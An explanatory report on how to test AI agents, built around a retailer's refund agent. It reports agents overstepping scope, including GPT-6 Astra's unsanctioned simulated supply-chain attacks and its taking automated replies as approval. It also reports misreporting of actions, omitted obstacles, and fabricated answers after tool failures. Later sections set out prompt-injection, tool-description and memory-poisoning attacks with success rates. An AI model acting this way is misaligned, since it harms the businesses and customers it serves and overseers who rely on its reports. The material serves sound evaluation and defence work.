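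The models in that comparison date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones do better. GPT-5 scores 79% on τ-bench's shop tasks, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, but the 79% includes the rule-breaking runs that Cao and colleagues later disqualified. The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, still has this problem. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), success in its shop and airline tasks depends on the final database and the information given to the user, much as in the original. In the telephone tasks, the checker tests only whether the final state meets the required conditions. Barres and colleagues' software can also check whether particular calls appear in the trajectory, so a company that adapts it could require an identity check.

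### Credit only for following the rules

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) include policy compliance in the success measure of *ST-WebAgentBench*. The IBM researchers wrote 375 tasks for agents that use a web browser to work in a code repository, an online shop's back office and a customer database. They attached 3,057 policy instances to these tasks, covering six concerns: asking for consent, staying within authorised areas, not improvising or inventing data, respecting the order of authority, resisting manipulation and handling errors openly. The company's rules outrank the user's preferences, which outrank the task. For example, if company policy requires new code repositories to be private, an agent should keep a new repository private even when the user asks for a public one.

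The main measure, completion under policy (CuP), is the share of tasks that the agent completes without violating a policy. Three open-source agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but their average CuP was 15.0%, so about 38% of the completed tasks included a violation. CuP was 18.2% on tasks with one active policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Agents may lose track of rules as the list grows, but the drop doesn't prove this, because every extra rule is another chance to fail and the tasks with more rules may also be harder.

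The agents are old, so their low completion rates aren't a guide to current products, but the gap between the two scores persists in the results for GPT-5. CuP treats trivial and serious violations alike, as did the filter that Cao and colleagues used. Levy and colleagues also report a risk ratio, which divides the number of violations in each category by the number of policies in that category. The retailer could use it to check whether an agent that rarely breaks rules overall often breaks the consent rules.

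A completion score can also miss breaches of confidentiality. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tests agents on customer relationship management, the software that companies use to track sales and support. The leading agents succeeded at about 58% of tasks in a single exchange with the user, but only about 35% when the task took several exchanges, partly because they struggled to obtain the missing information. They did best at carrying out set workflows, with the top agents exceeding 83% in a single exchange. The agents also showed little awareness of what was confidential. Instructions about confidentiality helped, but often made the agents worse at the tasks, so a company that adds such instructions should run the completion tests again.

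### Emulated tools

Building a working database and a set of tools takes a lot of programming. ToolEmu, introduced by Ruan, Dong and colleagues in 2023, reduces that work by having a language model make up what each tool would return. Yao and colleagues say it is meant to expose the safety risks that arise when agents use tools incorrectly. With an emulator, the retailer could describe its payment service in a paragraph and see how the agent handles an accidental refund of 55,000 dollars. It could test a hundred such situations in less time than a programmer would need to build one working tool.

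An emulator may respond differently from the real service. It might accept an order number that doesn't exist, so an agent could appear to succeed with a call that the real service would reject. It might also lose the record of a payment it reported five calls earlier, so the agent could appear to pay twice. There may be no reliable end state to check, and an agent that notices something artificial in the replies may behave differently. Testers should therefore try to reproduce an emulated failure with working tools before treating it as confirmed. An emulated test with no failures is weaker evidence, because the emulator may never have produced the situation that would make the agent fail.

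### Tests of staying within scope in 2026

Some kinds of overreach are too dangerous to test on live systems. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used language models to simulate every part of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI gave the exercise to GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model, to test whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

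GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI ran it on a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

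According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI clarified the instructions to put everything off limits except a list of local systems. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. A test that gave credit just for asking would therefore have favoured the model that attacked most often. The checker has to confirm that someone with authority approved the specific action.

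The rates apply to the model without its usual protections, so they don't predict how often customers will see such attacks. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. It still thinks the model could attempt the same things outside a simulation.

Milder overreach is common among other models too. In July, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model AISI had tested on its cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. The later exercise counted only completed supply-chain attacks, so the model's 6.3% rate there isn't comparable.

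In OpenAI's own tests in realistic browsing and office settings, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions, using excessive access or getting around controls. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI has an interest in these results, but they don't necessarily contradict AISI's. In a cybersecurity exercise, the agent's assigned work is to break into systems, and only the boundary separates a permitted attack from a forbidden one, a position a refund agent is rarely in. Together, the results are a good reason not to assume that an agent that stays within scope in one kind of work will do so in another.

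In late September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She had the same concern about how it told users what it had done, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original report did not name them, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

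The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it persist through obstacles. The retailer could test for this conflict by blocking the authorised route and leaving an unauthorised one open. For example, the supervisor could decline the 55-dollar refund while the agent still has a tool that issues gift cards without approval. If the agent then sends a 55-dollar gift card, it has bypassed the supervisor's decision to satisfy the customer.

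Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Testers who rely on those reports could miss when a blocked agent looked for another route, so the tool log has to be the main evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in a simulated workplace harder to interpret.

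## Testing with hostile documents, tool outputs and memories

An outsider can also write text to divert an agent from its task. Suppose somebody sends the retailer a damage report on the lamp, and one sentence tells the agent to pay the refund into a different account. The agent should treat the report only as evidence. If it obeys the sentence, the retailer has suffered a prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a document, message or tool output as an instruction.

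This can happen because the company's instructions, the customer's request and the tool results reach the model as one sequence of text. Special markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the model's design keeps the parts separate, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a model is likely to follow one wherever it appears. Deleting every sentence that resembles an instruction wouldn't work, because ordinary documents contain many legitimate ones, such as payment instructions on an invoice or a refund request in a customer's email.

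### Useful work and attacker success

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the test design that several of the 2026 studies reuse. *AgentDojo* simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The bank, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs. The four environments together have 629 pairs.

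Testers place the hostile text where an outsider could plausibly write and the agent will read during the task, such as the body of an email. After each run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using language models to emulate the tools or grade the runs, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack those models too.

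They report three measures: the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack with no harmful side effects, and the share of pairs in which the attacker succeeds. Three hypothetical refund agents show why a tester needs all three measures.

| Hypothetical agent | Useful work, no attack (%) | Useful work, under attack (%) | Attacker success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
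| Refuses most payments | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Abandons the task when it sees hostile text | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| Ignores hostile text and finishes the task | 90 | 88 | 0 |

Attacker success alone doesn't distinguish them, yet anyone could stop the middle agent from paying refunds by sending it hostile text.

An agent can appear safe in tests because it fails to act or isn't capable enough to carry out an attack. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in AgentDojo under the default instructions, but the trajectories showed that the agent often put off payments whose details were incomplete. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act. In the 2024 experiments, more capable models were easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection worked.

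### Fixed and adapted attacks

Many evaluations use the same hostile text in every test, so a defence can score well by recognising that text or similar wording. A real attacker can rewrite the text when an attack fails.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the rewriting. A language model drafts hostile text and receives only the number of agents that carried out the attacker's goal. It then suggests why the draft failed and writes another, repeating this for six rounds. It has no access to the agent's instructions, the model's internals or the name of the defence. The table shows attacker success on GPT-4o-mini under four of the ten defences.

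| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack (%) | Adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters hostile text | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DataFilter | Filters hostile text | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| ProtectAI | Filters hostile text | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DRIFT | Limits actions to those the user's request calls for | 2.6 | 6.4 |

A company that tested PIGuard only with the fixed attack would have concluded that it blocked everything. PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced useful work by a quarter to a half on every model, even when there was no attack, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. DRIFT reduced it by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of information came from and restricts its use accordingly, gave the best protection overall but reduced useful work the most on four of the five models.

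GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the fixed attack works less often on newer ones. It succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. A fixed test on such a model can't show whether a defence works, because there is almost nothing for it to block.

The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves the agent to decide. "Refund 55 dollars on this order" leaves it little, whereas "deal with everything in the returns inbox" lets the emails determine what it does, so hostile text can pass as ordinary data. Adapted attacks against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified everything and in 54.2% when the user left the action to the document. Testing only precise requests would miss much of this risk.

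The success rate of a single attempt understates what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 will work about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). When Hofer and colleagues used an automated attacker against GPT-5, about 5% of attacks succeeded, but at least one of four independent attempts succeeded in 30% of cases. If each attempt had a 5% chance, at least one of four would succeed in at most 20% of cases, so the two figures must average over somewhat different runs.

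Attacks that the researchers developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. An attack's success or failure on one system is therefore weak evidence of whether it will work on another, so testers need to run the attack search against the model, harness and defence that the company will use.

A failed search doesn't set an upper limit on attack success either. Ma and colleagues allowed six rounds, and against some weak defences their adapted text did worse than the fixed attack, because they required it to differ from all the starting examples. Stronger attackers may find more attacks that work. They cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which attackers with access to model weights, a lot of computing power and full knowledge of the defences pushed success above 90% against many published defences. People often helped to create those attacks, which makes them harder to repeat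 as a routine test. A useful report therefore includes what the attacker knew, how many attempts it had and the share of cases in which at least one attack worked, since a real attacker would use the best one.

Restricting what an agent can do may help more than trying to recognise hostile text. *IterInject* (2026) also revised attacks using feedback. On AgentDojo with a DeepSeek model, its attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the benchmark's own text. A defence that isolated tool calls from untrusted content reduced both rates to 0.4%. Attacks worked more often in the banking tasks than in the travel or office tasks, probably because an attacker's request for a payment looks much like a customer's, which is also a problem for the retailer's agent.

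### Hostile tool descriptions

An agent reads a description of each tool before deciding which to use. Many companies connect outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to agents. The tool's publisher writes the description, and the harness adds it to the model's input when it registers the tool. An attacker can hide an instruction in the description, and the agent may act on it without calling that tool.

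Suppose the retailer adds an outside tool for printing shipping labels whose description contains a false rule about where refunds should go. The agent follows the rule when it uses the retailer's own refund tool, but it never calls the label tool, so that tool's call logs would be empty. The tester should run the same refund tasks with and without the false rule in the description, then compare the refund calls and the final payments.

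Injection tests that use only documents don't cover hostile instructions in tool descriptions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites a test called MCPTox as evidence that such instructions can systematically compromise agents. However, attacks designed for tool results become far less successful when placed in tool descriptions, according to *MCP-ITP* (2026). *When the Manual Lies* (2026) offers 32 test cases in six categories of risk, including unauthorised emails and uploads of local files.

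Testers have to determine the outcome of a run from what the agent did. A run with a poisoned tool, for example, counts as compromised only if the agent did what the attacker wanted. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines how an evaluation can be fully reproducible and still produce a result that depends partly on the label given to the treatment.

A tool that passes this test can change afterwards. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP has no built-in way to tie a tool to a fixed version of its description. A company can save the description it tested, compare it with the current one before each session, and repeat the tests if the description has changed. An automatic comparison is better than a quick read because descriptions can contain invisible characters.

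### Why memory poisoning takes two sessions

Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects a later session. The damage can last because an agent may treat its own notes as facts, and many memory systems don't record where a note came from.

As with planted facts, a single session can't show that memory caused the agent's behaviour, because the hostile sentence would still be in the model's input. The tester has to end the session, remove the damage report and start a new one with an ordinary request. If the agent then pays the wrong account, but doesn't in a control run where the hostile content never entered memory, memory is the likely cause.

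The attack works only if the system stores the content, a later search retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. The system stores the content in 400 of them, a later search retrieves it in 200 of those, and the agent acts on it in 100 of those 200.

40% × 50% × 50% = 10%

That means 400 attempts are stored, 200 are retrieved and 100 are acted on. The percentages can be multiplied only because each is a share of the cases that passed the previous stage.

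This calculation assumes only one later session, but a stored note can affect many. In this example, a stored note has a 25% chance of causing the action in each session. If the sessions are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in five is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. The attacker then succeeds in about 31% of the original attempts, three times as many as with one session.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the stages separately on six models. The results below are for attacks that were meant to cause an action and were followed by a request on a related subject.

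| Model | Stored (%) | Retrieved (%) | Acted on when retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |

The products are about 69% for GPT-5.5 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude is much safer overall, almost entirely because it seldom stores the hostile content. Once such content is in its memory, Claude acts on it more often than not, so a company that pairs it with a separate program for writing memories should test that combination separately. To get enough data on the later stages, the researchers placed poisoned notes directly in memory instead of relying on the few that Claude had stored. When the later request was on an unrelated subject, the full attack produced an action at most 5% of the time for any model.

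### What each test counts as success

Three other tests from 2026 measure different parts of this chain. MPBench, from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), has a write phase and a retrieval phase. The retrieval phase measures what the agent does as well as what the search returns. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) looks mainly at the agent's final response. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows hostile text through a series of later tasks.

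| Measure | What counts as success | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| MPBench, write phase | Memory contains the hostile directive or a paraphrase | All attempts |
| MPBench, retrieval phase | The agent's later behaviour reflects the directive | Attempts that passed the write phase |
| MemPoison | The later response matches the one the attacker wanted | All poisoned cases |
| MemoryDojo, insertion | Memory contains the hostile text, a rewording or a fragment | All runs |
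| MemoryDojo, retrieval | The search returns any of these | All later sessions |
| MemoryDojo, later effect | The agent carries out the attacker's goal | All later tasks or, separately, all runs |

If each attempt is followed by one later session, the invented case would score 40% in MPBench's write phase and 25% in its retrieval phase, because the agent acted on 100 of the 400 stored notes. It would score 10% on MemPoison's measure. MemoryDojo would report 40% for insertion, 20% for retrieval and 10% for later effect. The term "attack success rate" is also confusing because AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, whereas MPBench requires only that the agent stored something.

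### Storing more freely

Dash and colleagues ran MPBench's 3,240 attack cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the hostile directive in 34.3% of cases and later followed 17.4% of the directives it had stored. Hermes stored the directive in 66.7% of cases and later followed 64.7% of those it had stored. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

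Both agents used the same model, so most of the difference probably comes from the memory design. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, which helps it remember a customer's preferences but also helps an attacker. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The difference was greatest when the hostile text stated a plausible false fact and contained no command. OpenClaw stored the false fact in 8.3% of these cases and Hermes in 64.5%.

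How often an agent stores malicious instructions can be a poor guide to how often the attacks succeed. OpenClaw stored 67.9% of instructions that took effect only after the user said something agreeable, and 18.3% of direct commands to remember something. But it later followed only 13.8% of the stored conditional instructions and 44.2% of the stored direct commands, so the two kinds of attack succeeded at similar rates overall, about 9% and 8%.

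Dash and colleagues also tested four existing detectors of prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable commands or repetition but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Retraining or adapting the detectors on memory attacks helped some of them but didn't close the gap in coverage. A false statement about the refund policy can be worded exactly like a true one, so a detector that sees only the wording has little basis for telling them apart.

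The study used one model. For email, Slack and web tasks, the harness put the hostile content in a block labelled as untrusted instead of delivering it through a tool. Real systems often have no such label, so the rates could be higher in practice.

### Harm that appears after storage

MemPoison has 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. At level 1, a single false record is harmful by itself, such as a note that refunds no longer need approval. At level 2, the attacker splits the false information across several records that each look harmless. One note might say that trusted customers have their own refund limit, another that the lamp's owner is trusted, and a third that the limit is 500 dollars. At level 3, a single record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing the monthly refund report.

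Gao and colleagues ran the cases on ten models and tried several defences. A write-time consistency check examines each new record before the system stores it. The mixed defence adds a filter for unusual records and gives less weight to unreliable sources during retrieval.

| Responses matching the attacker's target (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
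| Write-time check | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Reliability weighting at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Mixed defence | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The write-time check removed about 90% of successful attacks at level 1, 56% at level 2 and 64% at level 3. Gao and colleagues call the remaining failures a structural blind spot, because the check judges a record before anyone knows what it will be combined with or when the agent will use it. That explanation is convincing, but a company would still have good reason to keep the check and add other defences, since it removed more than half of the successful attacks at the harder levels and lowered accuracy on clean tasks by less than one percentage point.

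Level 2 attacks work only if the search returns all their pieces together. Under the write-time defences, 38.6% of these attacks got into memory but failed because the search didn't return every piece. Better search could therefore make more of them succeed, so a company that upgrades its search should repeat the test.

Another option is to check information when the agent is about to use it. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets untrusted memory reach a sensitive action only after a person or another model confirms the exact value. Tests of such a system have to include wrong confirmations, because the software treats a hostile account number as trusted once somebody approves it.

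Memory defences also need testing against attacks adapted to them. Pulipaka and colleagues refined a model's standing instructions until it rarely stored hostile content, then let the attacker adapt to those instructions. For attacks aimed at the assistant's conversation, the rate at which hostile content was stored rose from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi-K2.6 and from 1.2% to 15.2% for GPT-5.5. It stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A defence that works on one model may need replacing when the company switches to another.

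### Five memory systems after one attack

MemoryDojo joins AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences, with each task in its own session. The attacker acts only once, by adding hostile text to one tool result. In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues ran 93 sequences, each set in a single environment, with GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. The hostile text appeared in the first session of each sequence.

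A-Mem stores linked notes, Graphiti stores a graph of facts, Letta keeps memory in layers, Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora links facts to records of past events. This Memora is not the test of the same name by Uddin and colleagues. The researchers tested each of the five systems with fixed hostile text and with a version that another model had revised for that system.

| Fixed attack, except where stated (%) | Insertion | Retrieval | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, adapted attack | Runs affected | Runs affected, adapted attack |
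|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 14.5 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 66.7 |

Four systems stored the hostile text almost every time, so measuring insertion barely distinguishes them. That measure also counts fragments that may be too incomplete to cause harm. Measuring retrieval distinguishes the systems better. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the whole hostile text, but its search returned only short facts that did not include it.

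Unlike in the invented case, these columns can't all be multiplied together, because the retrieval rate already includes runs in which the system stored nothing. A-Mem retrieved hostile content in 89.8% of later sessions, and the agent acted on it in 23.4% of those. Multiplying these two rates gives the 21.0% in the table.

The results for Letta and Graphiti show why the test reports both tasks and runs. Under the fixed attack, Letta carried out the attacker's goal in twice as many later tasks as Graphiti, but in fewer runs. Letta's failures were therefore concentrated in poisoned runs that failed repeatedly. For the retailer, that could mean a series of misdirected refunds until somebody noticed.

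Adapting the attack worked differently against Mem0 and Letta. It got more of the hostile text into Mem0's memory. In Letta, it raised retrieval only slightly but increased the share of retrievals that led to action from 23.6% to 64.1%. A test with the fixed text alone would have found fewer later tasks affected in Letta than in A-Mem or Memora, but under adapted attacks Letta had the most of the five systems.

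Hostile content can also spread when an agent acts on a poisoned note and saves a record of what it did, because later searches can find both the note and the record. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, so removing the original note may not end the attack.

The amount of information already in memory also affects the results. In another experiment, the researchers loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory before a mixed sequence of tasks, then used the adapted attacks. Letta no longer carried out the attacker's goal in any later task. Memora did so in only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45.2% of runs included at least one such task. A company's agent will usually have months of notes, so testers should fill its memory with realistic records before they attack it.

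## Testing failure by breaking tools on purpose

Tools also fail when nobody is attacking them. The retailer's payment service may time out, its order database may lock for a few seconds, and a search may return half the records without warning. The agent can't always finish the job when this happens, so a test has to check four things to establish whether it failed safely.

| Condition | What the tester looks for when the payment service stops responding |
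|---|---|
| No further damage | The payment records show no second payment, and other orders are unchanged |
| No false report of success | The agent doesn't tell the customer that her money is on its way unless the records show a payment |
| Recoverable state | The case is still open, and the approval and the attempted payment are on file |
| Clear handover | A particular person or team receives the case, with a note of what the agent did and what it doesn't know |

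If success rate is the only measure, an agent that meets all four conditions but leaves the refund unpaid scores the same as one that pays it twice.

### A layer between the agent and its tools

Fault injection means causing errors on purpose to see how a system responds. Testers usually do this with a small program that sits between the agent and its tools. The program passes most calls through unchanged, but at chosen moments it delays a reply, replaces it with an error message or removes part of the data. The tester then knows exactly what went wrong and when, which is rarely true of a real outage.

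An agent can get past temporary faults, such as a locked database, by waiting and trying again. With lasting faults, such as a withdrawn permission, it has to find another way to do the task that the company allows, or stop. Silent faults produce no error message. For example, an order search might return only one of the customer's two lamp orders, with no sign that the other exists. A test that uses only temporary faults will favour an agent that retries everything.

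It also matters whether the tool acts before the fault occurs. The program can block the payment request, so no money moves, or let the request through and discard the reply, so the customer already has her 55 dollars. The agent receives the same timeout message in both cases.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures, in four groups, based on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill.

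| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
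| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination is how often it gives a success higher confidence than a failure. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and reflects both calibration and discrimination.

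Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. A task that fails every time also scores 1, so unlike pass^k, this measure is separate from how capable the agent is. Fault robustness is

R = min(success rate with faults / success rate without faults, 1)

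An agent whose task completion rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, while one that falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95 despite completing far fewer tasks. The ratio also doesn't show whether the agent reported the extra failures honestly or caused harm. The researchers average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

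The study covered 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of encountering one of seven faults.

| Fault | Share of injected faults (%) |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30 |
| Server error | 25 |
| Too many requests (rate limit) | 20 |
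| Network failure | 15 |
| Incomplete data | 5 |
| Unreadable reply | 3 |
| Empty reply | 2 |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Most models scored close to 1 for fault robustness, and rewording the request often did more harm than breaking the tools. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The retailer therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's stated confidence to decide which refunds go to a person.

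The high scores for fault robustness are weaker evidence than they look. In the published pseudocode, the injection program itself retries a faulted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). With faults injected into 20% of calls, the agent receives an error in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105). About four in five runs of ten calls would therefore expose the agent to no faults. Incomplete, unreadable and empty replies together would appear about once in 500 calls. The program also never runs the tool before reporting a fault, so the test doesn't cover cases where the tool runs but its reply is lost.

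*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher test and got a different result. It rejected tool calls at random while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B filled gaps in course timetables. Rejecting 10% of calls noticeably lowered the model's scores, and rejecting 30% lowered them further. The model averaged 156 steps per task in the main experiment, so even the 10% rate probably meant a dozen or more rejections per run. A fault-robustness score is hard to interpret without the number of faults the agent encountered.

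### Combined and replayable faults

Real customers reword their requests on the same days that services fail, so *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) varied the number of repeated runs, the wording of the request and the rate of faults together. The rewordings included synonyms, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. A program graded each run by checking the final state of the simulated calendar, booking system, support desk or shop.

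Success fell from 96.9% under normal conditions to 84.0% when the test combined reworded requests with faults. The drop of about 13 points is well short of the paper's claim that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20% to 40%. The experiment used 20 tasks, two runs per setting and two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

Gupta also injected one type of fault at a time and concluded that rate limits do the most harm. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts, so the conclusion rests on a difference of four runs. A comparison of two agent designs is similarly uncertain. A simple design that alternates reasoning with tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also reviews its own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. The combined test design is more useful than these rankings because a company can apply it to its own agent.

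When faults are random, two agents attempting the same task may meet different ones. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) includes a fault plan in each of 6,800 tasks. A plan might make the second call to a particular tool time out, and using the same starting number for the random choices reproduces the plan. A developer can then change the retry instructions and rerun the agent with the same plan. A language model may still take another route and never make the second call, so a fair comparison requires several runs and a count of the faults that occurred.

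Sigdel and Baral have so far published results only for three hand-written programs that don't use a language model. Each completed 25% of the 1,000 test tasks, and none completed a task with a rate limit or an authorisation failure. On tasks with timeouts, adding a routine that repairs faulty calls raised the recovery score from 0% to 50%, but the success rate stayed at about 50%, so a developer who looked only at the recovery score would have overestimated the benefit.

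### Wrong answers after a tool fails

If an agent admits that it couldn't get the data, somebody else can look for it, but a confident wrong figure gives nobody a reason to look. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents do each. Their 30 tasks use real files and databases, a command line and a local web server. The operating system blocked agents from reading forbidden files, the web server produced some network and login errors, and a program injected the other faults. Temporary faults had a 50% chance of clearing on each retry.

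Four models produced 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct one. An answer was correct if it gave the right result, even through a workaround. It was fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. Two other models graded a sample of 216 runs in the same way and agreed on 94% of them. When asked instead to name the agent's behaviour, such as retrying in a loop or drifting off the task, they agreed on only 67%.

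| Fault (%) | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Command failed | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

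Partial data was by far the worst fault. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the answer was 48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this, since the agent correctly added up the rows it had, but a manager would be just as misled. The 38.3% is probably too low for data that really was incomplete, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the reply had nothing to cut or distort and was left unchanged.

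To check whether the content of the reply caused the errors, the researchers kept the fault at the same point and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, which they seldom questioned, and in 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal. After a partial or malformed reply, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

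Fabrication rates also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, although they reached the correct answer about equally often (67.6% and 62.9%). A company that compared only their success rates would have missed most of this difference. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated 27.2% of its answers when the data was partial.

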